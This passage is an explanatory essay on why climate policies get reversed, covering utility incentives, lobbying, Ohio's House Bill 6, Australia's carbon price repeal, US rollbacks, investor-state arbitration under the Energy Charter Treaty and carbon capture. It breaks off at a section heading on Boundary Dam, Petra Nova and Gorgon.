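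Climate policy gets reversed partly because the stakes are unequal. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a few people with a lot to lose organise more easily than many people who each have a little to gain. Suppose a climate law is worth $30 a year to each of 10 million people and costs five companies $40 million a year each. Its annual benefits total $300 million, against $200 million in costs. But each company can sensibly spend millions on a campaign for repeal, while few citizens will give up a day's pay to defend $30. The benefits of cutting CO2 are even more widely spread, because many go to people in other countries or not yet born.

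### Why regulated utilities like to build

Many American utilities are monopolies whose prices a state commission controls. The commission lets the company recover its running costs and earn a return on the money it has invested. Leaving out taxes, the rule is:

allowed revenue = running costs + depreciation + (allowed rate of return × value of plant not yet depreciated)

If the utility spends $100 million on fuel, its customers repay the $100 million and it makes no profit. If it builds a $1 billion power station and the allowed return is 8%, customers repay the $1 billion over the station's life and also pay a return of $80 million in the first year. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that a company regulated this way has reason to use more capital than it needs, as long as the allowed return exceeds its cost of raising money. The utility loses that return if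 an energy-saving programme or household-owned solar panels make the new station unnecessary.

Meredith Fowlie (2010), in *Emissions Trading, Electricity Restructuring, and Investment in Pollution Abatement*, found evidence of this incentive. When American coal stations had to cut their nitrogen oxide emissions, those under traditional regulation were more likely than those selling into competitive markets to choose equipment that was expensive to build.

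Utilities have an incentive to build, whatever the fuel. A wind farm is expensive to build and needs no fuel, which suits a utility that can own it. Xcel Energy, a large utility in Colorado and the Midwest, called its plan to replace fuel spending with wind farms "steel for fuel". Utilities have more reason to resist change when somebody else would own the new equipment, or when they would have to close a power station before customers had finished paying for it.

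### Who organises against climate laws

The political scientist Leah Stokes studied state renewable energy laws in Texas, Kansas, Arizona and Ohio for her book *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020) to find out why many of them failed to gain enough supporters to protect them. Her explanation starts with what she calls the "fog of enactment". When a law is new and technical, neither legislators nor lobbyists can predict its effects, and legislators and their staff admitted this to her. Once the law is in force, utilities and fossil fuel companies find out what it costs them and organise to weaken it.

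Stokes (2021), in *Short Circuiting Policy Book Talk*, lists several ways that opponents of climate policy get it reversed: lobbying, obstructing the officials who implement the law, intervening in elections, going to court and paying for campaigns that pose as grassroots movements. In Texas, a fossil fuel lobbyist reportedly worked from a desk in a key senator's office, according to *A Direct Line to Legislators and Regulators*, a chapter of *Short Circuiting Policy*. In Arizona, the largest utility admitted in 2019 that its parent company had given $10.7 million to political groups in 2014, when voters were choosing two of the commissioners who regulate the utility. In 2016, the commission ended new customers' access to net metering, which paid households the full retail price for their surplus solar power.

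Kuptel (2024) restates the argument in terms of feedback loops. A clean-energy law gives its supporters money that helps them win more laws, while opponents push back after a delay. The outcome therefore depends partly on how much the new industry grows before its opponents notice what it costs them. Clean energy can also benefit when a law's effects are hard to foresee. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Energy Policy* describes a large federal bill with two little-noticed sections that forced utilities to buy power from small renewable generators.

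*Peering Through "The Fog of Enactment"*, the Breakthrough Institute's review of Stokes's book, mainly objects that the two sides are less clearly divided than she suggests. Net metering rewards people who can afford solar panels and shifts grid costs to poorer households, so some advocates for the poor sided with the utilities against it, while some conservatives sided with environmental groups. Some utilities have also set stricter targets than the law requires. Stokes notes that nearly all Colorado's utilities had committed to 80% clean power by 2030. Such commitments would be expected where utilities can own the replacement plants, because they earn a return on the capital they invest.

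In *Carbon Captured* (2020), Matto Mildenberger explains why carbon-intensive industries keep their influence when governments change. The owners of a coal mine or steelworks usually have allies in the main right-wing party, and their workers' unions have allies in the main left-wing party, an arrangement he calls "double representation". In Norway, where business and unions regularly negotiate policy with the government, it led to early carbon taxes that spared much of heavy industry. In the United States and Australia, which lack such negotiations, climate policy depended more on who was in power and was easier to overturn.

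Jeff Colgan, Jessica Green and Thomas Hale (2021) argue in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* that conflict over climate policy depends on what people own. Climate policy threatens the value of assets such as coal mines and oilfields, while climate change threatens the value of coastal houses and farmland. Owners who could lose everything fight hardest. As fossil fuel assets lose value, their owners should have less money to spend on politics, while damage from floods and fires leads more people to support climate policy.

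On this account, opposition should eventually weaken, but that may take a long time. The owner of a coastal house can ask for a sea wall or subsidised insurance instead of a carbon price, and may also have a pension invested in oil companies. Coal's share of American electricity fell from about half in 2007 to about 15% in 2024, yet the broadest federal reversals came after that decline.

### Ohio's House Bill 6

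In 2008 Ohio required its utilities to get 12.5% of their electricity from renewable sources by 2025 and to cut customers' consumption by 22%. The bill passed with almost no opposition. Utilities and large industrial customers later turned against it, and in 2014 Ohio became the first state to freeze such targets. The two-year freeze weakened the companies and groups that supported renewable energy, and Stokes argues in *Short Circuiting Policy* that this helped the next rollback pass.

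Ohio's House Bill 6 became law in July 2019. Its main purpose was to rescue two nuclear stations affiliated with the utility FirstEnergy, using about $1 billion from electricity customers. It also charged customers for the losses of two old coal stations, one of them in Indiana. The law lowered the state's renewable energy target to 8.5% and ended its energy efficiency requirement.

FirstEnergy secretly gave about $60 million to Larry Householder's political operation. He used it to elect allies, become speaker of the Ohio House, pass a bill subsidising nuclear stations and then defeat a campaign for a referendum on it. The company spent about 6 cents for each dollar of the subsidy. A household would have paid 85 cents a month for the nuclear stations, too little for most people to organise against.

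In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, FirstEnergy admitted its part and paid $230 million (Associated Press, *Jury deliberating in corruption trial of ex-FirstEnergy executives*, 2026). In March 2023 a federal jury convicted Householder and Matt Borges, a lobbyist and former chairman of the Ohio Republican Party, of racketeering. Householder received 20 years in prison and Borges five. The US Supreme Court refused to hear their appeals on 27 April 2026 (Associated Press, *Supreme Court denies appeal of ex-Ohio House speaker’s and lobbyist’s convictions*, 2026). Householder's lawyer said his client would seek a presidential pardon.

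The case against two former FirstEnergy executives, Chuck Jones and Michael Dowling, is unresolved. Prosecutors say they paid a $4.3 million bribe to Sam Randazzo, who soon afterwards became chairman of the commission that regulates Ohio's utilities. The defence says the money was a legal settlement for Randazzo's clients and that he stole it. Randazzo pleaded not guilty and died in 2024. Jurors could not agree on a verdict in March 2026, and a grand jury indicted the two men again in June (WVXU, *Former FirstEnergy executives indicted again on public corruption charges after mistrial*, 2026). They also face federal charges, and Householder faces state charges over campaign money and ethics violations. The executives' second trial is set for January 2027, the month a new state attorney general takes office (Wilkinson, *House Bill 6 bribery case is driving this year's Ohio AG race*, 2026).

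Ohio did not restore its earlier renewable and efficiency targets, even after the convictions. A judge blocked the nuclear charge in December 2020, days before it was due to begin, and the legislature repealed it in 2021. Customers kept paying for the coal stations until a law passed in 2025 ended the subsidy. In December 2026 the legislature sent the governor a bill that would suspend court orders against state laws until all appeals are over, according to WVXU's *Republicans pass bill on authority of Ohio attorney general* (2026). Under such a rule, Ohioans might have paid the nuclear charge for months while the case continued.

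House Bill 6 is an imperfect example of carbon lock-in because most of the money was for nuclear plants, which emit almost no CO2. FirstEnergy was protecting plants that struggled to compete with cheap gas. The case is stronger evidence that a utility can use politics to protect its assets than that it will always defend fossil fuels.

### Australia's carbon price

Before the 2010 election, Australia's prime minister, Julia Gillard, promised that her government would not introduce a carbon tax. The election left her Labor Party without a majority, and she agreed to a carbon price with the Greens and independents whose support she needed. From 1 July 2012, several hundred large emitters paid A$23 for each tonne of CO2. Tradable permits were due to replace the fixed price in 2015. The government returned more than half of the revenue to households through tax cuts and higher benefits, and gave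 many exporters most of their permits free.

Industry resisted through both main parties, as Mildenberger's account predicts. Mining and manufacturing associations paid for advertisements against the carbon price, and the opposition leader, Tony Abbott, promised to repeal it. On Labor's side, Paul Howes, who led the Australian Workers' Union, warned in 2011 that his union would withdraw its support if the policy eliminated a single job. Abbott won the 2013 election but needed Senate votes from a party led by Clive Palmer, a mining magnate. The Senate passed the repeal on 17 July 2014.

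Voters also disliked the carbon price, which 63% opposed in a 2012 poll by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. It came at a bad time, because electricity prices had risen by 70% after inflation between June 2007 and December 2012. The Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, attributed the rise mainly to network costs. *Impact of the carbon price on Australia's electricity demand, supply and emissions* (O'Gorman and Jotzo, 2014) estimated that the carbon price added about 10% to household electricity prices, but opponents could easily blame it for much more of the increase.

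The carbon price was cutting emissions when it ended. O'Gorman and Jotzo estimate that it cut power-sector emissions by 11–17 million tonnes over its two years. Australia had no comparable policy until 2023, when a Labor government tightened emission limits on the country's largest industrial sites and let them trade credits. While the carbon price was repealed, the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a public fund that invests in clean energy, survived because Palmer's party refused to abolish it. The national renewable energy target also survived, although parliament reduced it in 2015. Businesses depended on both, whereas few supporters of the carbon price could point to a direct gain from it.

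### Federal reversals in the United States

In July 2025 Congress cut short the clean-energy tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. To qualify, new wind and solar projects had to start construction by 4 July 2026 or be running by the end of 2027. The credit for buying an electric car ended in September 2025. The credits for nuclear power, batteries and carbon capture run for longer.

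On 12 February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repealed its 2009 endangerment finding, the formal determination that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger public health and welfare. It also repealed all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles (Jones Day, *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding*, 2026). The agency later repealed its limits on greenhouse gases from fossil fuel power stations. A coalition led by New York challenged that decision on 1 October (Setty, *Blue States Fight EPA Rollback Of Power Plant Climate Rules*, 2026).

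Health and environmental groups challenged the repeal of the endangerment finding in the federal appeals court in Washington on 18 February. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. EPA* records that 22 states and several large cities followed in March. *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026), a blog post that supports the repeal, reports that in April the court declined to set a timetable for the main arguments until it had dealt with other motions. In July many of the challengers asked for a 30-day pause so that the EPA could redo analysis it had changed after the public commented. Menton suspects they want to delay the case until a Democratic president can take office in 2029. On 5 October the court refused to suspend the repeal (Lotshaw, 2026, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Nix Of GHG Endangerment Finding*).

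The effects of the case could outlast the Trump administration. Jeff Holmstead, a lawyer at the firm Bracewell, says Trump officials have made clear that they want the case to reach the Supreme Court (Bracewell, 2026). A new president can replace an ordinary regulation, though it takes years. But if the Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Air Act does not let the EPA regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles, Congress would have to pass a new law to restore the standards.

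The Department of Energy used emergency powers to keep old power stations running. In May 2025 it ordered Consumers Energy to keep the J. H. Campbell coal station in Michigan open, eight days before the station was due to close. The department renewed the 90-day order and issued similar ones for other stations. Consumers Energy reported a net cost of $80 million by the end of September 2025, which regulators allowed it to recover from customers across the region. The department said it was preventing blackouts. Michigan and environmental groups denied that there was an emergency and challenged the orders in court.

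President Trump also exempted nearly a third of American coal plants from limits on mercury and other toxic emissions, according to the plaintiffs in NRDC's *Motion for reconsideration Air Alliance Houston v. Trump* (2025). They argue that the exemptions let owners stop investing in the equipment needed to comply. This could make the limits harder to bring back, since owners would have to start investing again.

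Companies did not drive all these decisions. Consumers Energy had planned to close Campbell, and E&E News' *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts* reports that industry groups were among those that asked the court to reject the endangerment repeal. But oil and gas groups have defended the EPA in court over its move against California's vehicle rules, according to *Fuel Groups Say Courts Must Stay Out Of Calif. Waiver Fight* (Setty, 2026). Party ideology seems to explain the coal orders better than the plant owner's wishes do. But Stokes found that utilities and industries dependent on fossil fuels had worked for years to erode Republican support for clean energy, so the ideology may partly result from earlier lobbying.

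### Separating lobbying from public opinion

A company that lobbies against an unpopular law may get the result it wanted even if its lobbying had no effect. In *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode (2019) tried to measure the effect of lobbying on the climate bill that failed in the US Senate in 2010. They used share price movements to estimate what each listed company stood to gain or lose from the bill, then related this to its lobbying spending. Companies that expected to lose lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain, and lobbying overall reduced the bill's chance of becoming law by an estimated 13 percentage points. The estimate depends on a model of how spending changes votes, and it concerns a bill that never passed rather than the repeal of an existing law.

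Lobbying can also affect what politicians think voters want. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2019) surveyed senior congressional staff for *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* and compared their answers with estimates of public opinion in their districts and states. Most staff underestimated support for limiting CO2, and those with more contact with business groups tended to make larger errors. The sample was small, and business groups may seek out staff who already agree with them.

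Voters sometimes punish governments for climate policy without much encouragement from industry. In *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy* (2016), Stokes found that Ontario's governing party lost between 4% and 10% of the vote in areas close to wind turbines. The provincial government had taken decisions about where to build them away from local councils. In New York, which has a Democratic government, Governor Kathy Hochul led an effort in 2026 to weaken the state's climate law, arguing that complying would cost households too much. The resulting deal delayed the law's regulations to 2028 and made its 2030 emissions target non-binding, according to Quartz.

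Lobbying also affects public opinion. Stokes argues that interest groups influence party leaders, and that voters follow the leaders of their own party. If so, when Republican voters oppose a clean-energy law in a survey, their opposition may be the result of an earlier lobbying campaign.

In the undergraduate paper *An Empirical Investigation into Carbon Lock-In*, Marenz found that countries using more fossil fuel for electricity had slightly stricter environmental policies between 1990 and 2012. The institutional loop would suggest a different result, but this is weak evidence against it because Marenz did not measure lobbying, and countries with more pollution have more reason to regulate it.

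### Policies that create their own supporters

In 1997 the German government proposed to cut the payments for renewable electricity that its feed-in law had guaranteed since 1991. Metalworkers, equipment makers and farmers who owned wind turbines demonstrated against the cut, and a parliamentary committee rejected it by eight votes to seven (Staffan Jacobsson and Volkmar Lauber, *The politics and policy of energy system transformation*, 2006). The law's supporters included members of the governing conservative party, so it did not depend on one party staying in power.

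The American tax credits also had beneficiaries, many of them in Republican districts. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending the credits. But party leaders put the cuts to the credits into a large bill that also extended income-tax cuts, and only two House Republicans voted against the final version. The credits were less than three years old, and many of the factories they encouraged were unfinished. No Republican had voted for the law that created them. Existing wind and solar farms kept the credits they had already earned, so the owners who had invested most had less reason to oppose the cuts.

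Germany's fixed payments for renewable electricity grew more expensive as more projects were built. By 2014 the surcharge to fund them had passed 6 cents per kilowatt-hour on household bills, while many large industrial users were largely exempt. The government began to replace the fixed payments with auctions for new projects, but it kept paying the owners of existing projects the rates it had promised them.

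## Investment treaties that protect fossil fuel projects

Spain also promised fixed payments to wind and solar farms, but unlike Germany it cut the payments to existing projects after the financial crisis. Foreign investors took Spain to international tribunals, and Tienhaara (2026), a policy brief critical of the system, counts 50 such claims. The investors relied on the Energy Charter Treaty, signed in 1994, which protects foreign investment in all kinds of energy. Oil, gas and coal companies use this and similar treaties to challenge governments that ban drilling or close power stations.

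### How a claim works

Investor-state arbitration is based on treaties in which governments promise to treat one another's investors fairly and not to take their property without compensation. Many of these treaties let investors enforce the promises by suing the government before an international tribunal. *ISDS vs. the Climate* (Perrone, Sullivan and Changoe, 2026), a report campaigning against the system, puts the number of agreements that allow this at more than 2,600. Only foreign investors can sue under them, but a domestic company can sometimes qualify by owning its project through a foreign subsidiary.

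Investors mostly rely on two of the treaties' promises. The first concerns expropriation, which is direct if the state takes an asset or a legal right, and indirect if the owner keeps the asset but the state's measures destroy most of its value. The second promise, "fair and equitable treatment", is broader. Tribunals ask whether the government acted arbitrarily or went back on assurances the investor had reasonably relied on.

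Many claims go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), which is part of the World Bank. Each side usually appoints one arbitrator, and a third presides. The tribunal decides whether it has jurisdiction, whether the state broke the treaty and how much the state owes. It normally awards money and cannot strike down laws. ICSID's member states must enforce its awards like final judgments of their own courts, so an investor can pursue a state's commercial property abroad. The UK Supreme Court has ruled that states cannot use immunity to stop the registration of these awards, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *News in Brief*.

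The losing side has no ordinary right of appeal, but it can ask a new three-person committee to annul the award on narrow grounds, such as a wrongly formed tribunal or a failure to give reasons. The committee cannot replace the tribunal's decision with its own. If it annuls the award, the investor can bring the claim again before a new tribunal.

### Rockhopper and the value of an unbuilt oilfield

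In August 2014 the British company Rockhopper paid about €36 million for a group of companies that had applied to produce oil at Ombrina Mare, a field off Italy's Adriatic coast. Italy had banned drilling within 12 miles of the coast in 2010, but in 2012 it had exempted pending applications, including this one. After large protests and a campaign for a referendum, parliament removed the exemption in December 2015, and the government rejected the application a month later.

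The tribunal ruled for Rockhopper in 2022 on a narrow point, as IISD's *ICSID tribunal finds that Italy committed an unlawful expropriation* explains. Italy's environment ministry had approved the project on 7 August 2015, and an Italian decree required the government to grant the concession within 15 days of that approval. The tribunal held that this gave Rockhopper a right to the concession, which Italy had directly expropriated. It did not need to decide whether Italy had treated the company fairly. Pierre-Marie Dupuy, the arbitrator Italy had appointed, joined the ruling but wrote that Rockhopper would have lost on fair treatment, because it could not reasonably have expected permission to drill so close to the coast. The reasoning helps a company whose project has passed its last environmental test much more than one still waiting to pass it.

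The tribunal then had to put a value on a field that had never produced any oil for sale. It could have started from what the investor had spent. The alternative was to estimate the profit the field would have made, a method known as discounted cash flow:

value of a project = sum of (expected profit in each year ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years until then)

The result is sensitive to the discount rate and to the expected profit, which depends on a forecast of oil prices. A profit of €30 million a year for 15 years is worth €228 million at a discount rate of 10%, but €175 million at 15%.

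Italy valued the field at €13 million, based mainly on the 2014 purchase, while Rockhopper forecast future profit of €275 million. The tribunal chose €184 million, Rockhopper's own estimate from before the purchase, reasoning that a company hoping to buy cheaply had no motive to exaggerate. The cost of dismantling the existing well brought the award to about €190.7 million before interest, according to ICSID's *Decision on Annulment* (2025). The previous owner had spent about €18 million on exploration, but Rockhopper acquired the results of that work when it bought the companies. Refunding the purchase price would have cost Italy about a fifth of the award.

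The risk of refusal would roughly explain the gap between €36 million and €184 million. If the field was worth €184 million with a concession and nothing without one, a purchase price of €36 million implied about a one-in-five chance of getting the concession, or less, since the price covered other assets too. The tribunal held that the approval of August 2015 had removed this risk, so Rockhopper should be paid as if the concession had been granted. On Dupuy's view of what the company could expect, the risk remained, and a sum nearer the purchase price would have been easier to justify.

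In June 2025 a committee annulled the whole award because Charles Poncet, the arbitrator Rockhopper had appointed, had not disclosed that he faced a criminal prosecution in Italy in the 1990s, which ended with no conviction standing. The reason was unrelated to oil or climate policy. The committee was unanimous, according to *Insights from the Annulment for Improper Constitution of the Arbitral Tribunal*, a law journal article.

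Rockhopper had insured itself against annulment and collected €31 million (KeyFacts Energy, *Rockhopper Announces Disposal of Italian Assets*, 2025), nearly as much as it had paid for the companies. It filed a new claim in September 2025, and Meg Kinnear, a former head of ICSID, will chair the new tribunal (IISD, *New Tribunal Constituted for Rockhopper v. Italy Resubmission*). Italy could end up owing more than before, as Spain did. Spain got a €128 million award annulled because of an arbitrator's apparent bias, but a second tribunal awarded the same investors €262 million (Mealey's, *Split Tribunal Says Spain Owes Investors 262M Euros After Resubmission*, 2025).

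### Claims over coal in the Netherlands and Germany

In 2018 the Dutch government decided to ban coal from electricity generation by 2030. The German companies RWE and Uniper owned three of the country's four remaining coal stations, with two belonging to RWE and one to Uniper. Both companies had opened new stations there a few years earlier. In February 2021 RWE filed a €1.4 billion claim under the Energy Charter Treaty, and Uniper filed its own that April.

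Neither claim led to a ruling on whether the ban broke the treaty. Uniper agreed to drop its case in 2022 as part of a German government bailout, according to Climate Change Laws of the World's *Uniper v. Netherlands*. The Netherlands challenged RWE's claim in the German courts, arguing that EU law does not allow a company from one member state to bring this kind of arbitration against another member state. Germany's Federal Court of Justice agreed in July 2023, according to SOMO's *Energy giant RWE withdraws billion-euro claim against the Netherlands*, and RWE withdrew its claim in October.

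The companies had also sued in the Netherlands. In November 2022 a Dutch court ruled that the state owed them nothing, because they could have foreseen limits on such large emitters and had been given time to adjust (Insurance Journal (2022)). The long notice period thus helped the government in court, but it also let the stations burn coal for up to another decade.

Vattenfall, a power company owned by the Swedish state, had more success with an earlier claim. It was building a coal station at Moorburg in Hamburg when the city limited the station's use of cooling water from the river Elbe. In 2009 Vattenfall brought a treaty claim against Germany for about €1.4 billion. The two sides settled in 2010, and Hamburg issued a permit with looser conditions. The station opened in 2015. In 2017 the EU's highest court found that Germany had approved it without properly assessing the harm to migrating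 fish, and it closed in 2021. When Germany later paid coal companies to close their plants, it had them give up their right to bring treaty claims.

### The estimate of $340 billion

Tienhaara, Thrasher and colleagues (2022), in *Investor-state disputes threaten the global green energy transition*, estimated what governments might owe if they cancelled oil and gas projects that were not yet producing. They started with 55,206 projects in early development and matched each owner's home country with the treaties it had signed. They found that 334 treaties protected 10,506 of the projects, or 19%. The expected profit from these projects was $60 billion to $234 billion, depending on future oil and gas prices. Protected projects that were further along added $32 billion to $106 billion, for a total of $92 billion to $340 billion.

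The upper figure is the cost if governments cancel every protected project, every investor sues and wins, tribunals award the full expected profit, and prices are high. Those conditions are unlikely to occur together. Oil prices would probably fall as the world gave up oil, which would also reduce the claims. However, the estimate leaves out coal, pipelines and gas terminals. The Conversation's *How treaties protecting fossil fuel investors could jeopardize global efforts*, written by members of the same team, adds that they could identify only the location of each owner's headquarters, so they missed projects protected through subsidiaries elsewhere.

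Even the upper figure is well below the trillion-dollar estimates of stranded fossil fuel assets, but some of the countries exposed are poor. Mozambique, Guyana and Venezuela could each face claims of more than $20 billion, roughly Mozambique's annual economic output. A country can avoid the risk by not signing such treaties. Boston University (2025) counted 218 protected oil and gas projects in the eight countries that share the Amazon, and presented Brazil as a model because it has stayed out of treaties with investor arbitration. Foreign oil companies have still invested heavily in Brazil.

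### Leaving the Energy Charter Treaty

Under the Energy Charter Treaty's sunset clause, investments made before a state leaves keep their protection for another 20 years. Italy left at the start of 2016, but Rockhopper could still sue it because the company had invested in 2014. France, Germany and Poland left in December 2023, and the UK left in April 2025. The EU's own exit took effect on 28 June 2025, according to Mondaq's *What Options Remain For Investor-State Arbitration Under The ECT?*, so investments made before then keep their protection against the EU until 2045.

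The remaining members adopted a revised treaty in December 2024. According to Aceris Law, a law firm, the revised treaty has excluded some new fossil fuel investments in the EU from protection since 3 September 2025. This change matters mainly for EU member states still in the treaty, and it does not affect disputes that investors filed before that date.

In 2026 a group of EU governments agreed that the sunset clause has no effect between them and that the treaty never allowed investors from one member state to take another member state to arbitration (Mondaq's *Intra-EU Energy Arbitration After Komstroy*). About 70% of the 162 cases investors had brought under the treaty by December 2023 were disputes of this kind, so the agreement would remove most of the risk if everyone accepted it.

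Tribunals and courts outside the EU often reject objections based on EU law. Mondaq's *Singapore court upholds intra-EU ECT arbitration award* reports that in January 2026 a Singapore court upheld an award of £183 million against Poland over a coal project, despite such an objection. RWE dropped its claim because it was a German company and German courts had ruled against it. The EU agreement does not cover Swiss or Japanese investors. Mealey's *Climate Experts Denied Leave To Participate In German Coal Phase-Out Arbitration* (2026) describes a Swiss investor's challenge to Germany's closure of its coal plants.

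Other claims were pending in 2026. Perrone and colleagues list one by ExxonMobil over the Dutch government's closure of a gas field, which was prompted more by earthquakes than by climate concerns. Another concerns the proposed coal mine in Cumbria, which a British court blocked on climate grounds.

### Do claims deter climate policy?

Critics argue that the threat of a claim alone can weaken a policy. New Zealand banned new offshore oil exploration in 2018 but left existing permits alone, and its climate minister said a more aggressive plan "would have run afoul of investor-state settlements". After the Canadian company Vermilion threatened a claim, France changed a draft law to allow the renewal of oil permits until 2040. Some experts suspect that Denmark chose 2050 as its end date for oil and gas to avoid disputes with licence holders.

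The New Zealand statement is the best of this evidence because it comes from someone involved in the decision. But a minister may blame a treaty for a compromise that he had other reasons to make. Cancelling a permit can also lead to a lawsuit in a country's own courts, so a government might have spared existing projects without any treaty. The same doubt applies to Moorburg, since Vattenfall was also suing in Hamburg. Researchers cannot observe the laws that officials dropped before anyone outside the ministry saw them, and those would be the most important cases if deterrence is strong.

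States also win often. In July 2026 a tribunal rejected a €598.7 million claim against Slovenia by the British company Ascent Resources over a 2022 fracking ban (Simson, 2026). The tribunal ordered Ascent to pay Slovenia €3 million in costs. Arnold & Porter (2026), the law firm that defended Bulgaria, reports that a €967 million claim over investments that included a coal power station was dismissed. The largest claim over a single climate decision sought more than $15 billion for President Biden's cancellation of the Keystone XL pipeline. It failed in 2024 because the trade agreement it relied on had ended before the cancellation.

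Investors won at least part of their claim in 37% of ICSID cases decided in the year to June 2026, according to ICSID figures published in Kommersant's *Споры государств с иностранными инвесторами в 2025–2026 годах сместились в сферу ТЭКа*. The share was 53% in calendar 2025, so a single year's figure is a poor guide to how often investors win. These cases come from every industry, and most have nothing to do with climate policy.

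An investor's claim may deter a government even if the government will probably win. If Slovenia had estimated a 37% chance of losing and having to pay the full claim, the ban's expected cost would have been about €220 million, plus years of legal fees. A small country may be unwilling to take that risk even for a policy it thinks is lawful. But a large claim does not always make a government drop its policy. Slovenia kept its ban, and the Netherlands kept its coal law.

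Investment treaties also protect clean energy projects. IISD's *Investor–State Disputes in the Fossil Fuel Industry* (2022) attributes almost 20% of all known cases up to 2020 to fossil fuel investors, more than to any other industry. But under the Energy Charter Treaty, claims against Spain, mostly from renewable energy investors, make up nearly a third of the 162 cases. In *Investor-State Dispute Settlement*, CSIS, an American think tank, expects clean energy's share of claims to grow along with the industry and argues that arbitration will help the industry by making investment safer.

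Treaty protection plausibly encourages investment in wind and solar farms, which are expensive to build and cheap to run, so their owners lose heavily if a government cuts the payments it promised. But the same protection makes it riskier for governments to offer generous support. Spain, which has an interest in the matter, has said that the prospect of claims discourages states from adopting energy transition policies at all. Clean-energy investors do not always win their claims. In July 2026 a tribunal rejected a €353 million claim against Germany over new rules for wind power (Mealey's, *Tribunal Dismisses Wind Power Investors' 353M Euro Claim Against Germany* (2026)).

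## Carbon capture and other technologies that extend fossil fuel use

A treaty may entitle the owner of a coal station or gas field to compensation if a government closes it. An owner who would rather stay open can try to avoid closure by burning less fuel, switching to a cleaner one or capturing the CO2. These measures can cut emissions, but they can also prolong a plant's life or justify building a new one where replacing fossil fuels would have cut emissions further.

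### The sailing ship effect

Old technologies sometimes improve quickly just as a new one threatens them. W. H. Ward named this the "sailing ship effect" in 1967. In the 19th century, sailing ships grew larger and needed fewer sailors for their size while steamships were taking over their routes. The usual explanation is that competition from steam pushed shipbuilders to improve sail. This would fit Unruh's observation that established firms often respond to a new technology by improving the old one.

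Some historians doubt that the sailing ship effect occurred. Mendonça (2013), in *The "sailing ship effect"*, found that sailing ships modernised before steamships had become effective competitors, so steam could not have been the cause. Howells (2002), in *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition*, re-examined two supposed examples of the effect, found it in neither, and concluded that it was probably rare if it occurred at all. But De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2023), in *Is the "sailing-ship effect" misnamed?*, found the effect in a new statistical analysis of sail and steam. De Liso (2021) also claims five other clear cases.

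It is hard to show that competition from a new technology caused an old one to improve. Engineers might have improved the old technology anyway, or borrowed parts from the new one. The effect on emissions depends less on why a plant was improved than on what it replaces.

### Gas as a bridge fuel

Burning gas in a modern power station emits about half as much CO2 per megawatt-hour as burning coal. Supporters therefore call gas a "bridge" that cuts emissions while cleaner sources grow. Leaks weaken the case, because gas is mostly methane, which warms the climate much more per tonne than CO2 does. Ramón Alvarez and colleagues (2012), in *Greater focus needed on methane leakage from natural gas infrastructure*, calculated that a new gas station is better for the climate than a new coal station from the start only if less than 3.2% of the gas escapes. In 2018 Alvarez and another team estimated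 that the American gas industry leaked 2.3%.

Gas is usually better for the climate than coal, but a new gas power station may displace wind farms and batteries, and it commits the world to decades of emissions. *Blue Energy, GE Vernova Advance 'Gas Bridge' Model to Unlock Nuclear Finance* (Patel, 2026) describes a plan to supply data centres with gas power paired with small nuclear reactors, which would make the reactors less risky to finance. The gas will be a bridge to nuclear power only if the developers go on to build the reactors.

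Developers also sell gas power stations as "hydrogen-ready", meaning they could later burn hydrogen, which releases no CO2. Many can burn only a blend of hydrogen and natural gas at first. Because hydrogen holds about a third as much energy as methane in the same volume, a blend of 30% hydrogen by volume gets only about 11% of its energy from hydrogen and cuts CO2 by about 11%. The label describes only the turbine and doesn't guarantee that anyone will supply clean hydrogen at a price the owner will pay.

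### How carbon capture works

Carbon capture and storage (CCS) is meant to let a plant keep burning fossil fuel while keeping most of the CO2 out of the air. *Carbon capture and storage* (2024), a report by the Clean Air Task Force, an American group that favours the technology, explains the usual method. Exhaust gas passes through a tank in which a liquid containing amines, chemicals that bind to CO2, flows downwards. Pumps move the liquid to a second tank, where heat drives off the CO2, and the amines then return to the first tank for reuse. The first patent on the process dates from the 1930s.

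After capture, compressors squeeze the CO2 until it behaves almost like a liquid. A pipeline or ship takes it to a storage site, where the operator injects it into porous rock, often more than 800 metres down, beneath a layer that keeps it from rising. Geologists cannot always predict how the rock will respond. At Snøhvit, a Norwegian gas project, the CO2 could not spread as far as they had expected, so pressure rose, and after three years the operator had to switch to another formation.

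Heating the amines and running the compressors takes energy, so a coal station with capture might burn a quarter more fuel for the same output. This "energy penalty" affects the cost per tonne. In a hypothetical example, a coal station generates electricity for $70 per megawatt-hour and emits 0.9 tonnes of CO2 for each megawatt-hour. With capture, it produces 1.125 tonnes, captures 90% of that and releases 0.11. Its electricity then costs $115 per megawatt-hour.

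cost per tonne avoided = extra cost ÷ (emissions without capture − emissions with capture) = $45 ÷ (0.90 − 0.11) ≈ $57

Dividing the $45 by the 1.01 tonnes captured gives only $44, but running the capture equipment produced some of that CO2. Poor performance raises the cost much more. If the equipment used as much energy but captured only half the CO2, each tonne avoided would cost $133.

The cost of capturing CO2 depends partly on how concentrated it is. In the IEA commentary *Is carbon capture too expensive?*, Adam Baylin-Stern and Niels Berghout (2021) estimate that capture costs $15–25 a tonne where the CO2 is almost pure, as in gas processing, and $40–120 where it is dilute, as in cement works and power stations. These figures exclude transport and storage.

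A company has no reason to pay for carbon capture unless it faces a carbon price or a rule, receives a subsidy, or can sell the CO2. At Sleipner, a gas field in the Norwegian North Sea, the operator already had to remove CO2 to make the gas saleable. A Norwegian carbon tax that began at $51 a tonne made it cheaper to store the CO2 than to vent it. Sleipner has operated since 1996 and had stored over 19 million tonnes by the end of 2022, according to Clean Air Task Force.

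### Boundary Dam, Petra Nova and Gorgon

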